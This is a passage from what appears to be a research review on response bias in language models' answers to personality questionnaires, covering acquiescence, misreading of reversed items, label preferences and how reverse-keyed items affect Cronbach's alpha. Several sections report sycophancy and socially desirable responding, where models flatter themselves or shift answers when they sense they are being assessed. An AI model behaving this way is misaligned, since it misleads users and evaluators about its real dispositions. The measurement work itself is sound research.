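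A share of 84% for neuroticism means that the inventory is a poor way to rank these models on neuroticism. The models could still have dispositions, because a disposition that they all share adds nothing to Var(T). Meyer and colleagues also warn against concluding that models lack dispositions.

The sign of the correlation does not depend on the assumption that trait and bias are independent, because the two terms containing Cov(T, b) cancel in the derivation of the covariance. The percentage depends on it slightly, because a correlation between trait and bias makes the formula exaggerate how far the share is from 50%. If trait and bias correlated at 0.5 across models, the true share for agreeableness would be about 78% instead of 80.5%.

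The limits of the answer scale are a bigger problem. They push the trait estimates of strongly biased models towards 3, which hides any trait differences between those models. Dropping the five models that gave the same answer to every item removes only the most extreme cases.

### Related models

The confidence intervals treat the 56 models as independent respondents, but many of the models are related, such as the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Meyer and colleagues count these separately because they are distinct trained systems, though systems with the same developer and similar training data can still answer in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to the same test questions. Models agreed more often on a wrong answer if they had the same developer, the same base architecture or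 a similar size. Two Llama models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so the proprietary models may not be independent of one another either.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, acknowledges that models are not independent draws, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of models. Contreras repeated the main analyses leaving out each developer's models in turn, and found that one factor depended heavily on OpenAI's four models. The same check would show whether any of the correlations between F and R depend on a single developer's models.

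Because the models are related, the true intervals are wider than the published ones, and the exact percentages are less certain than the sign of the correlations. But the relatedness would have to be extreme to overturn the main result. By the usual formula, the weakest correlation in the full panel, +0.61, would still differ significantly from zero if the 56 models carried only as much information as 11 independent ones. Without the constant responders, the weakest correlation, +0.55, would need the equivalent of at least 14 independent models to remain significant.

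### What the equation leaves out

The equation has no term for how easy an item is to agree with. Nearly everyone agrees more with a mild statement than with an extreme one, whatever their trait level. If this effect is the same for all respondents, it shifts every F or every R by the same amount, which leaves the correlation unchanged but shifts the bias estimates for individual models, as with the statements about height.

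Konstabel and colleagues suspect that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are not equally open to bias. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* makes a similar point about rating scales in tests of emotional intelligence. If a respondent's bias has a weight of 1.5 on forward-keyed items and 0.5 on reverse-keyed ones, the covariance becomes 0.75 Var(b) − Var(T). This imbalance makes the covariance understate the bias, so it can't explain why the correlations are positive. But it contaminates the trait estimates by adding half the difference between the bias's effects on the two kinds of item.

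Researchers who study human surveys have run into this difficulty with a similar method, random intercept item factor analysis, which also gives each respondent one constant response bias. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* evaluated that method and found that it did not help recover individual scores free of wording effects. The equation may be good enough to show that bias dominates a panel of models, but not to give any one model a clean trait score.

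Some respondents also stay close to the midpoint while others use the ends of the scale. If most models were biased in the same direction, these differences in scale use would move F and R together and look like differences in bias. If trait levels were mostly high or mostly low, the differences in scale use would move F and R in opposite directions and look like differences in the trait. Neither effect is likely to be large here, because the models' biases go in both directions and their trait levels cluster around the middle. Meyer and colleagues say they deliberately kept the equation simple. Terms for item difficulty, extreme answers or midpoint use could be added, but estimating them would require questionnaires designed for that purpose.

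### Whether the bias is free of content

Meyer and colleagues describe the bias as a tendency to agree or disagree regardless of an item's content, but b can also reflect a reaction to content. A model that declines to claim human feelings might reject both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" because both statements presuppose such feelings. Its answers would then look like a general tendency to disagree.

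In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item per request. A single principal component, the weighted combination of questionnaire scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models. If this component reflected only acquiescence, agreement with every statement would rise along it, but agreement with some statements fell. Raters who had not seen the models' answers then judged the content of 289 items. Agreement with statements about inner life tended to rise with the component, while agreement with socially desirable statements tended to fall. Six rated properties together explained 22.1% of the differences between items, leaving most of the pattern unexplained.

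This component is not the same quantity as b, so the result doesn't show how much of the bias is a reaction to content. But it does mean that "regardless of content" is too strong a description of everything models share across questionnaires. The practical consequence is the same for anyone measuring neuroticism, since a reluctance to claim feelings isn't neuroticism.

### Stable differences that are not traits

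At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so much of the noise term e must consist of a model's own reactions to particular items. Averaging over 24 or more items removes these reactions from F and R, even though they may be real and lasting differences between models.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, tested whether models differ in more than a general lean in their ratings. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on fourteen qualities, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral they are, with five repetitions per rating, for about 75 million ratings. The researchers split the variance into what the models agreed on about a word, each model's general lean, each model's particular reaction to a word, and noise. Particular reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for associations with gender. In simulated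 data without such reactions, the figure stayed below 0.033%. A model's reactions on one quality were also easier to predict from its own reactions on the other thirteen than from other models' reactions. These ten models therefore differ in ways that a general lean can't explain. But they were rating words, not describing themselves, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences carry over to behaviour.

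Stability alone doesn't show that a questionnaire has measured a trait, because a model with a constant response bias also produces a recognisable profile every time. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that profiles from repeated questionnaires contain stable, model-specific information, although a model is harder to recognise across languages than within one. This is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' finding that a model's bias is itself stable in direction and size, especially within one inventory.

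Items written for language models may reduce the problem. Contreras wrote 300 of them, about behaviour such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The 240 agree-disagree items, about half of them reverse-keyed, yielded a 100-item questionnaire on which forward-keyed and reverse-keyed scores differed by at most 0.22 of a point within each factor. This result is somewhat too favourable, because Contreras used the answers of the same 25 models to choose the items and set their scoring direction, and two of the five factors kept few reverse-scored items. The questionnaire's scores were also only weakly related to the models' behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.09 with human ratings of their responses to ordinary prompts.

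## Why a model might agree with both statements

The bias estimate shows how far a model's answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items lean the same way, but not why. A model that tends to say yes, a model that overlooks the word "not" and a model that favours the number 4 can all produce the same two averages. Survey researchers have long faced the same problem with human respondents, and most of the explanations for models come from their work. These explanations differ in what they predict beyond the averages.

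| Cause | Forward-keyed answers | Reverse-keyed answers | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Move towards agreement | Move towards agreement | Survives flipping the answer options |
| Misresponse | Stay put | Move towards the forward-keyed answers | Changes direction between high and low scorers |
| Social desirability | Move towards the flattering pole | Move the opposite way | Looks like a trait difference |
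| Label or position preference | Move towards the favoured option | Move towards the favoured option | Changes direction when the options flip |
| Reluctance to claim experience | Move towards disagreement if about inner life | Move towards disagreement if about inner life | Weakens when the model answers for a person |
| Sycophancy | Move towards what the user seems to want | Move towards what the user seems to want | Changes with hints about the user's views |

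Several causes may operate in one model, and two models may lean for different reasons.

### Acquiescence

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that acquiescence in human surveys amounts to about 10%. One proposed reason is that people hesitate to contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire. Models learn from human writing, so they might have acquired the same habit.

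If they had, most models should lean towards agreement. The three older models that Sühr and colleagues tested did, but Meyer and colleagues found leanings in both directions among 56 models, which they count as evidence against acquiescence. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) found a similar split with 14,320 yes/no questions about what follows from statements containing words such as "probably" and "might". Its bias measure is a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct minus its accuracy where "no" is correct. Of 29 models, 15 leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no", with extremes of +0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B and −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B.

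The split rules out a tendency to agree that all models share. Individual models could still be acquiescent, because people also differ in this way. Some of the Brazilian students tended to agree with statements, and others tended to disagree.

Braun tested for acquiescence directly. Five models answered nine sets of questions about legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question had a neutral wording with two named options, such as whether a clause is valid or void, and four yes/no wordings, including "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, all five models gave the negative answer more often when the neutral question was reworded as a yes/no question. Mistral Small chose the second option ("void" in the example) 690 times out of 3,394 under the neutral wording, but said "no"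 1,978 times when asked whether it agreed. Four of the five models also said "no" more often to "Do you disagree", where "no" expresses agreement. Braun concluded that in English the models tend to answer "no" regardless of what it means, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The conclusion depends on a questionable comparison. For the "Do you disagree" wording, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option under the neutral wording. But a "no" here means the model considers a clause valid, so it should be compared with the first option instead. All five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen the first option. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times but answered "no" only 1,390 times.

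Braun's counts also allow a cleaner test, because "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree" work like a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item. A consistent respondent says yes to exactly one of the two, so "yes" makes up 50% of its answers to the pair. The table gives the actual shares of "yes" answers, calculated from the published counts.

| Share of "yes" across both wordings | English | German | Polish |
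|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 48% | 64% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 67% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 50% | 66% |

Scored this way, four of the five models lean towards "yes" in English and all five do in Polish, as people do. Some of them may have misread "disagree" as "agree". A model that did so would say "yes" twice to a statement it accepts and "no" twice to one it rejects, so its share of "yes" would rise above 50% only if it accepted most statements. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 did accept most of the English statements. Mistral Small and Llama-3.3-70B rejected most of them, so misreading would have pushed their shares below 50%. Llama-3.3-70B instead said it agreed with 38% of the English statements and disagreed with 92%.

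The fall in first-option answers from the neutral wording to the plain yes/no wordings is harder to interpret because the neutral wording always named the same option first. A preference for the first option, or for a word such as "valid", could have inflated the baseline. The results show that some models lean towards "yes", but all the questions concerned legal texts and had correct answers, so the same models may not do so when describing themselves.

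An earlier study by Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) found no consistent human-like acquiescence in models. Braun objects that the study's questions began with phrases such as "wouldn't you say", which can make a "yes" or "no" answer ambiguous.

### Misresponse

Misresponse means answering a reversed or negated item as if it were worded the other way. Reverse-keyed items often form a factor of their own, and in 1985 Schmitt and Stults asked whether careless respondents were the reason. In their simulations, such a factor appeared when only 10% of respondents missed the reversal. Weijters and Baumgartner reviewed both reversed and negated items in 2012.

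Suppose a respondent has no response bias but misreads a proportion m of the reverse-keyed items. F still equals T, while R becomes

R = (1 − m)(6 − T) + mT = 6 − T + 2m(T − 3).

A respondent with a trait level of 4 who misreads a quarter of the reverse-keyed items averages 2.5 on them instead of 2. A respondent with a trait level of 2 averages 3.5 instead of 4. The bias estimate is m(T − 3), where m is the proportion of reverse-keyed items misread and T is the trait level, so it is positive for high scorers and negative for low scorers. Because misresponse can produce bias in both directions, the split that is evidence against shared acquiescence doesn't rule out misresponse.

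Two other findings count against misresponse. If m is unrelated to T, the covariance of F and R across respondents is −(1 − 2m)Var(T), where m is now the average proportion misread. This is positive only if models misread more than half of reverse-keyed items. Misresponse would also make a model's bias change direction from trait to trait. For example, a model that describes itself as agreeable and calm would have a positive bias estimate for agreeableness and a negative one for neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues found instead that a model's bias keeps its direction and size across traits, particularly within one inventory.

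Language models have a record of trouble with negation. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism.

Newer models still do worse on negated questions, and how much worse depends on the form of the negation. In the benchmark by Hasan and colleagues, average accuracy was 71.0% for questions beginning "Is it true that" and 58.4% for the same questions beginning "Is it false that". Accuracy was 52.3% when the negation was part of an adjective ("incorrect", "invalid") and 33.6% when it was a separate word ("not correct", "not valid"). Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5% of the questions with the adjectives and to 84.5% of those with the separate "not".

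That last gap probably overstates how often models miss the "not". In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that…?" often invites agreement, and people who answer "yes" usually mean that it is correct. Hasan and colleagues note this ambiguity but score the answers literally. Questionnaire items are statements, so "I do not like poetry" doesn't have this ambiguity. The drop of about 13 points between "true" and "false" better indicates how much difficulty negation causes.

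Models can also lean toward one answer on questions without negation. Qwen3-0.6B nearly always answered "yes" to these, so it was right 99.7% of the time when the inference was valid and 3.0% of the time when it was not. Across the 29 models, a competence score based only on questions without negation correlated at 0.90 with the score based on all questions. Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, which makes their results more comparable to questionnaires that allow only a single number as the answer.

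To test the role of negation, Meyer and colleagues dropped every reverse-keyed item containing a negation from the personality inventory and recalculated the correlations between F and R across models. If overlooking "not" had caused the positive correlations, removing these items should have lowered them sharply. The correlations originally ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, and they changed by between −0.03 and +0.08. The Barratt impulsiveness scale also fits the general pattern, though only one of its 30 items contains an explicit negation. Negation therefore can't be the main cause in this panel. The test doesn't cover reversed items without a negation, and a model might still treat "I keep my cool" as just another statement about nerves.

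### Social desirability

People often give the answer that makes them look good. On an agreeableness scale, this raises F and lowers R. Someone with F = 3.5 and R = 2.5 who moves each answer half a point in the flattering direction ends up with F = 4 and R = 2. The bias estimate stays at zero, but the trait estimate rises from 3.5 to 4. Meyer and colleagues point out that social desirability therefore counts as trait in their analysis. If models differ in social desirability, the correlation between F and R becomes more negative, which is the opposite of what they found. If all models have the same amount, the average trait estimate shifts but the correlation stays the same.

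The flattering answer sometimes departs from the scoring key, contrary to what this argument assumes. The agents that Mercer and colleagues studied accepted both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable" because they interpreted each word favourably. On a scale with many such items, a preference for flattering descriptions would look like acquiescence. Before interpreting the bias estimate, researchers could check for this by having people rate how desirable each item is.

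Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that models shift their Big Five answers towards the socially desirable end when they can infer that someone is assessing them. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far such a shift can go. Nine models played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles. Each model answered the same 60 statements twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. On an ordinary rating scale, the scores of all nine models moved strongly towards the desirable end.

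Okada and colleagues divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes across personas. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) warn about a similar measure in a different experiment. If a model shifts every persona by almost the same amount, the standard deviation is tiny, so the effect looks enormous even when the shift is small. The instruction also shows only what a model can do on request. A model that already flatters itself when told to answer honestly has less room to make its answers more flattering, so it could get a lower score than a more candid model.

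A model can show both social desirability and response bias, and a balanced key removes only the response bias.

### Labels and positions

A model may favour an option because of its label or its place in the list. Hasan and colleagues summarise earlier work on text classification, in which Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that models favoured answers that were common words, or that had appeared often or recently in the prompt's examples. They measured this preference by giving the model an input with no content and recording which answer was most probable. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite similar evidence that models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labels of the options, and that correcting for this makes the answers more evenly spread.

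A model that answers 5 to every item when 5 means "strongly agree" may be acquiescent, or it may just favour the number 5. In both cases, its estimated bias toward agreement is +2. Reversing the scale so that 5 means "strongly disagree" distinguishes the two. An acquiescent model switches to 1 and its estimate stays at +2, while a model that favours the number still answers 5 and its estimate becomes −2.

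Meyer and colleagues flipped the scale, and their results on internal consistency held. This shows that the problem doesn't depend on one particular layout, but it doesn't separate the two causes. Under either cause, a model leans the same way on all items, so F and R still rise and fall together across models. Separating the causes requires comparing the direction of each model's bias before and after the flip.

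Choices between gambles offer more direct evidence. They contain no statement to agree with, so a model that leans towards option B regardless of the risk must be responding to the label, the position or some other feature of the format. Meyer and colleagues also found a strong response bias in such tasks. Much of what looks like yea-saying and nay-saying on questionnaires may therefore be a preference for high or low numbers, and the direction of that preference could easily differ between models.

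### Post-training and sycophancy

Post-training, including instruction tuning, rewards helpful and inoffensive replies. One known side effect is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to believe or want to hear. Okada and colleagues see socially desirable answers to questionnaires as the same tendency, except that the model follows broad social norms instead of one user's opinions. A sycophantic model might also mistake each statement for the user's own view and agree with it.

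Meyer and colleagues argue that neither form of sycophancy matches their data. Agreement with the user would make the bias one-sided, and a wish to please would show up as a trait rather than as bias. They conclude that known effects of post-training don't readily explain the bias. The argument is reasonable against sycophancy as a common cause, especially since a bare questionnaire item gives little hint of what the user believes. It is less convincing against post-training in general. The 56 models come from many developers, and one training recipe may reward compliance while another rewards caution, so the bias could be two-sided even if post-training caused all of it.

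Caution about claiming inner experience is one plausible explanation. Plisiecki and colleagues gave the questionnaires to their 50 models under a neutral prompt and again with an instruction to answer as a typical human. If models differ because some decline to claim experiences, those differences should shrink when the models answer as someone else. Items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy were among those where the differences shrank most. A score built from the items with shrinking differences correlated at 0.86 with the main component on which the models differed. However, that score is a weighted average of the models' neutral answers with only positive weights, so a general readiness to agree could also raise it. The evidence therefore supports a role for claims about experience but does not rule out acquiescence.

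Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that post-training may have created the component, because companies want assistants that are agreeable and don't pose as human. However, they note that a deliberate company policy should have moved models from the same company in the same direction, yet these models can score far apart. On the component, which runs from about −10 to +8, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro −10.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.5.

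Comparing models before and after post-training could show where the lean towards one option comes from, but Meyer and colleagues tested only finished assistants. If a base model, the text predictor that post-training starts from, already had the lean, the cause would lie in its original training text or its design. If the lean appeared later, testing saved copies from different stages of post-training could show when. The cause may well differ between model families.

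### A dispute about reversed items

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's conclusion seems to conflict with the negation check. They compared 47 ordinary language models with 14 "decision models", a new kind that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of writing text. Each model answered a Lithuanian workplace survey as each of 100 real employees, given eleven facts about that person, such as age, position and length of service. The survey has 68 items, and the 13 reverse-keyed ones concern attitudes to change at work and engagement with it.

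For each model, the researchers measured how far its average raw answers to the two kinds of item differed from those of 263 people. They expressed this difference in standard deviations of the acquiescence index among those people.

| Model | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | −0.85 | +6.20 |
| Kev 4B | +0.18 | +2.95 |
| Decider v1 27B | +0.18 | +1.99 |
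| Jev 1.13 | +1.10 | +0.92 |
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.41 | +3.68 |
| Median of 47 ordinary models | −1.20 | +1.40 |

Jev 1.13 and Solar Decide Flash agree more than people do with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, as acquiescence predicts. For seven of the 14 decision models, including the first three in the table, most or nearly all of the excess agreement comes from reverse-keyed items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė think this fits misresponse better than a general tendency to agree. Their most extreme case is Microsoft-Decision-1, which averages 3.86 on "I usually resist new ideas", whereas people average 1.86.

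The averages alone can't establish misresponse, though. By the equations for F and R, a lean towards agreement of about 1.57 and a trait score about 1.39 lower would produce Kev 4B's averages. This combination is realistic, because Kev 4B chooses the midpoint for 43% of its answers, compared with 21% among people. These employees mostly welcomed change, so a shift towards the midpoint lowers the forward-keyed answers and raises the reverse-keyed ones. Adding a lean towards agreement cancels the drop in the forward-keyed answers and doubles the rise in the reverse-keyed ones. The median ordinary model shows mainly the shift towards the midpoint, with little lean towards agreement.

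Microsoft-Decision-1's score of 3.86 is well past the midpoint, so a tendency to give neutral answers can't explain it. The model either misreads the statement or agrees with nearly everything. These are hard to distinguish using the survey, because both kinds of model would answer 4 on that item for an employee who welcomes change. GPT-5.4-mini, an ordinary model, averages 1.97 on the same item, close to the human figure, so the item itself is not the cause.

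The two studies can both be right. The correlation Meyer and colleagues reported reflects how 56 text-generating models differ from one another, so a few models that misread reversed items would hardly change it. Their check also removed only items with a negation. "I usually resist new ideas" contains none, at least in English, so a model that handles "not" correctly could still misread it.

The prompts also differed. Meyer and colleagues used no personas and asked one English question at a time, whereas the decision models received an English description of the employee, Lithuanian statements and usually all 68 items in one request. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė acknowledge that some models may handle the mixture of languages poorly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna exists as both a decision model and an ordinary model, which gives some idea of how much the set-up matters. The decision version scored 1.44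 higher on forward-keyed items and 0.47 higher on reverse-keyed items. In this case the change of format mainly added agreement with forward-keyed items, which misresponse does not predict. But the language mix and the sampling of answers changed along with the format.

An experiment could settle the matter by using two personas, one that clearly welcomes change and one that clearly resists it. The table shows how different models would respond to "I resist new ideas" if an accurate answer is 2 for the first persona and 4 for the second.

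| Kind of model | Persona that welcomes change | Persona that resists change |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 | 4 |
| Leans towards agreement by one point | 3 | 5 |
| Misreads the reversal | 4 | 2 |
| Answers 4 to everything | 4 | 4 |

The last two rows differ only for the persona that resists change. The same models should also answer "I do not resist new ideas", "I welcome new ideas" and "I do not welcome new ideas". A model that overlooks "not" would give the same answer to a statement and its negation, while one that misses the reversal would treat "resist" like "welcome". Ordinary and decision models would need the same personas and statements in a single language, with each item in a fresh context. Repeating the test with the answer scale flipped would show whether any remaining bias is toward agreement or toward a particular number on the scale.

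## How reverse-keyed items raise or lower Cronbach's alpha

When a model favours one end of an answer scale, the effect on Cronbach's alpha follows from arithmetic, whatever the cause of the bias. The same bias can produce an alpha above 0.9 or below zero, depending on how many items are reverse-keyed.

### What alpha measures

Alpha compares how much respondents differ on single items with how much they differ on the whole scale. For a scale of n items, a researcher recodes the answers, works out the variance of each item across respondents and adds these variances together. The researcher then adds up each respondent's recoded answers and works out the variance of these total scores. The formula is

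alpha = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total scores)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals vary more and alpha rises towards 1. If high scores on some items go with low scores on others, the totals vary less than they would with unrelated items, and alpha is negative, with no lower limit.

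The second form uses r̄, the average correlation between two recoded items:

alpha = n × r̄ / (1 + (n − 1) × r̄)

The two forms give the same alpha when all items have the same variance, as they do in the examples below. The second form shows more clearly that alpha depends on the number of items. An average correlation of 0.2 gives an alpha of 0.50 with four items, 0.71 with ten and 0.94 with sixty.

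Alpha doesn't show why items vary together. Suppose five of ten items measure worry, the other five measure punctuality, and the two traits are unrelated. If items correlate at 0.8 within each group and at 0 across groups, the average correlation is 0.36 and alpha is 0.85. A high alpha therefore doesn't show that the items share one cause. Even if they do, that cause may not be the trait they are meant to measure. Meyer and colleagues point out that a response bias can also make items vary together.

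### One set of answers, six scoring keys

Suppose a large group of respondents all have a trait level of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 but differ in response bias. In the trait-plus-bias model, each answer is 3 + b + e, where b is the respondent's bias and e is noise. In this example, b and e each have a variance of 1, and answers can fall outside the 1-to-5 range. Because everyone is at the midpoint, whether an item is forward-keyed or reverse-keyed doesn't affect the raw answers, so one set of answers to ten items can be scored with any key.

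If all ten items are forward-keyed, each has a variance of 2, so the item variances add up to 20. A respondent's total is 30 + 10b plus ten noise terms, so the totals have a variance of 100 + 10 = 110. Alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 20/110) = 0.91.

If two of the items are reverse-keyed, recoding turns their scores from 3 + b + e into 3 − b − e. Each still has a variance of 2, so the item variances still add up to 20. But in the total, the two negative b's cancel two of the eight positive ones and leave 6b. The variance of the totals falls to 36 + 10 = 46, and alpha falls to 0.63. With five reverse-keyed items, the bias cancels completely, so the totals vary only because of noise. Their variance is 10, and alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 20/10) = −1.11.

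| Reverse-keyed items out of 10 | Variance of totals | Average correlation r̄ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 74 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 46 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 14 | −0.03 | −0.48 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.06 | −1.11 |

Every row has the same respondents and answers. Changing only the key takes alpha from a value most researchers would call excellent to one that looks like a mistake.

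Choosing items by their effect on alpha makes the problem worse. Test makers often drop items that lower alpha, as Goldberg did when he built the IPIP-NEO-300. On the scale with two reverse-keyed items, dropping one of them raises alpha from 0.63 to 0.78, and then dropping the other raises it to 0.89. The remaining eight forward-keyed items look reliable but measure only the tendency to agree.

### Mixing trait and bias

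Real respondents usually differ in the trait as well. After recoding, each answer equals T + k(b + e), where T is the trait level and k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. Adding up n answers gives nT + n(1 − 2p)b plus noise, where p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items. If trait, bias and noise are independent, the first form of alpha becomes

alpha = n/(n − 1) × [1 − (Var(T) + Var(b) + Var(e)) / (n × Var(T) + n(1 − 2p)² × Var(b) + Var(e))]

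Trait and bias appear in the same places in the formula, except that the bias in the denominator is multiplied by (1 − 2p)², where p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items. This factor falls from 1 when p is 0 to 0.36 when p is 0.2 and 0 when p is 0.5. It rises back to 1 when every item is reverse-keyed, so a scale with only reverse-keyed items offers no more protection against bias than one with only forward-keyed items.

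Suppose the systematic variance of 1 in the example is now split equally between trait and bias, with the noise unchanged. The last column below gives the correlation between respondents' total scores and their true trait levels, which a researcher could not observe directly.

| Reverse-keyed items out of 10 | Alpha | Correlation of score with trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
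| 2 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Here alpha falls as the score becomes more accurate. The forward-keyed scale has the highest alpha because the bias makes its items look consistent. On the balanced scale, the bias cancels out of the total but still adds to the variance of every item, which lowers alpha.

An alpha of 0.74 would pass the common minimum of 0.7 even though the bias in this example is as large as the trait, so an acceptable alpha on a balanced scale doesn't show that response bias is absent. On longer scales the bias can be much larger. With 60 items, half of them reverse-keyed, alpha still reaches 0.70 when bias makes up 91% of the systematic variance and the average correlation between items is only 0.04. A balanced key removes the bias from the total score, so a researcher who wants to measure the bias has to look at the raw answers.

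Alpha can also be misleading on a long scale with a nearly balanced key. If respondents differ only in bias, with the same variances as before, a 60-item scale with 24 reverse-keyed items (p = 0.4) has an alpha of 0.42. With 27 reverse-keyed items, as on the neuroticism scale of the IPIP-NEO-300, alpha is −0.25, and with 30 it is −1.02. A positive alpha at p = 0.4 is therefore not enough to show any trait variance.

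### Twenty-nine instruments

If bias strongly affects answers, scales with more reverse-keyed items should look less consistent. On a long scale with only forward-keyed items, the mean correlation between items, r̄, is about equal to the share of an item's variance that comes from trait and bias together. On a long balanced scale, r̄ is about equal to the trait's share alone. The difference between these two values is the share due to bias.

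Meyer and colleagues compared p with r̄ across 29 instruments (the five traits of the IPIP-NEO-300 and 24 scales and tasks from a battery about risk-taking), counting each trait or facet as a separate instrument. Among the 56 models, p and r̄ correlated at −0.95 (95% CI −0.98 to −0.90). On instruments with no reverse-keyed items or almost none, r̄ averaged 0.61 and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, r̄ fell to near zero and alpha turned negative, reaching −0.52 on one of the behavioural tasks.

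These levels of r̄ are more informative than the correlation of −0.95. The correlation measures how closely the instruments follow a line but not how steep the line is, so a drop in r̄ from 0.40 to 0.35 could produce the same coefficient. If the instruments are otherwise comparable, a drop from 0.61 to near zero means that bias accounts for roughly 60% of the variance in a typical answer and the trait for very little. The alphas on the forward-keyed instruments are also consistent with an r̄ of 0.61, which gives an alpha of 0.86 with four items and 0.94 with ten.

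The instruments are not fully comparable, however. About half have few or no reverse-keyed items, and all of those come from the risk battery, whereas all five personality traits are close to balanced. Some of the difference in r̄ could therefore come from the subject matter. Several instruments are also facets of the same questionnaire, with the same format and similar items, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow. A stronger test would keep the subject constant by drawing forward-keyed, reverse-keyed and balanced sets of items from a single inventory.

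The result held when Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis in ten conditions, which varied whether earlier items were visible, whether answers came from generated text or from token probabilities, and in which order the options appeared. Some conditions put human participants' real answers into the context before each new item. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95, and no confidence interval extended above −0.67. The number of available instruments ranged from 22 to 30 across conditions. Splitting the models at 7.5 billion parameters changed the correlation by at most 0.09. Only the standard condition included the proprietary models, so these checks provide little evidence about them.

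Reversing the option order for all items could not have removed the effect, because it can change the direction of a model's bias but does not change Var(b) in the general expression.

### What reversed items cost in human data

Human answers to the same instruments also became less consistent as p rose, but much less so. The correlation between p and r̄ was −0.41, with a confidence interval from −0.68 to −0.05. On forward-keyed instruments people were less consistent than models, and on balanced instruments they were clearly more consistent. Meyer and colleagues conclude that bias inflates the models' consistency on the first kind, and that a real trait holds people's answers together on the second. (One task, a set of lotteries, has a different p in the two samples, because people saw the options in random order and models saw them in a fixed order.)

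Ordinary response bias would produce part of the human decline. On the IPIP-NEO-300, bias accounted for 9–16% of the systematic differences between people. If it accounts for 13% in the ten-item example, alpha falls from 0.91 with no reverse-keyed items to 0.88 with five.

The breadth of the traits may explain more of it. Items about different facets of a trait correlate less than items about one narrow topic. The five personality traits have six facets each and some of the most balanced keys in the study, so their average correlations could be low because the traits are broad, even if the reversed items did no harm. With 60 items, an r̄ of only 0.15 still gives an alpha of 0.91.

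Reversed items may also do harm, either because respondents answer them wrongly or because a sensible answer to a reversed item isn't always the exact opposite of the answer to a forward-keyed one. Psychologists have argued about this for decades. In 1996 Herbert Marsh asked whether positive and negative items about self-esteem measure meaningfully different things or whether the difference is an artefact of their wording. In 2013 van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne called reverse wording ineffective in the title of their paper. Meyer and colleagues accept that reversed items probably reduce validity modestly. But they think researchers may have blamed too much of the drop in consistency on poor items and too little on response bias, since scales answered by humans may also look more reliable than they are when every item is forward-keyed.

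Alpha can't settle this dispute. Compare two groups of respondents in the ten-item example. In the first group, bias makes up 13% of the systematic variance and everyone reads the items correctly. In the second there is no bias, but people misread one in ten reverse-keyed items at random. (The calculation assumes that trait levels centre on the midpoint of the scale.)

| | Bias, no misreading | Misreading, no bias |
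|---|---|---|
| Alpha, 10 forward-keyed items | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Alpha, 5 forward-keyed and 5 reverse-keyed | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Correlation of score with trait, 10 forward-keyed | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Correlation of score with trait, 5 and 5 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

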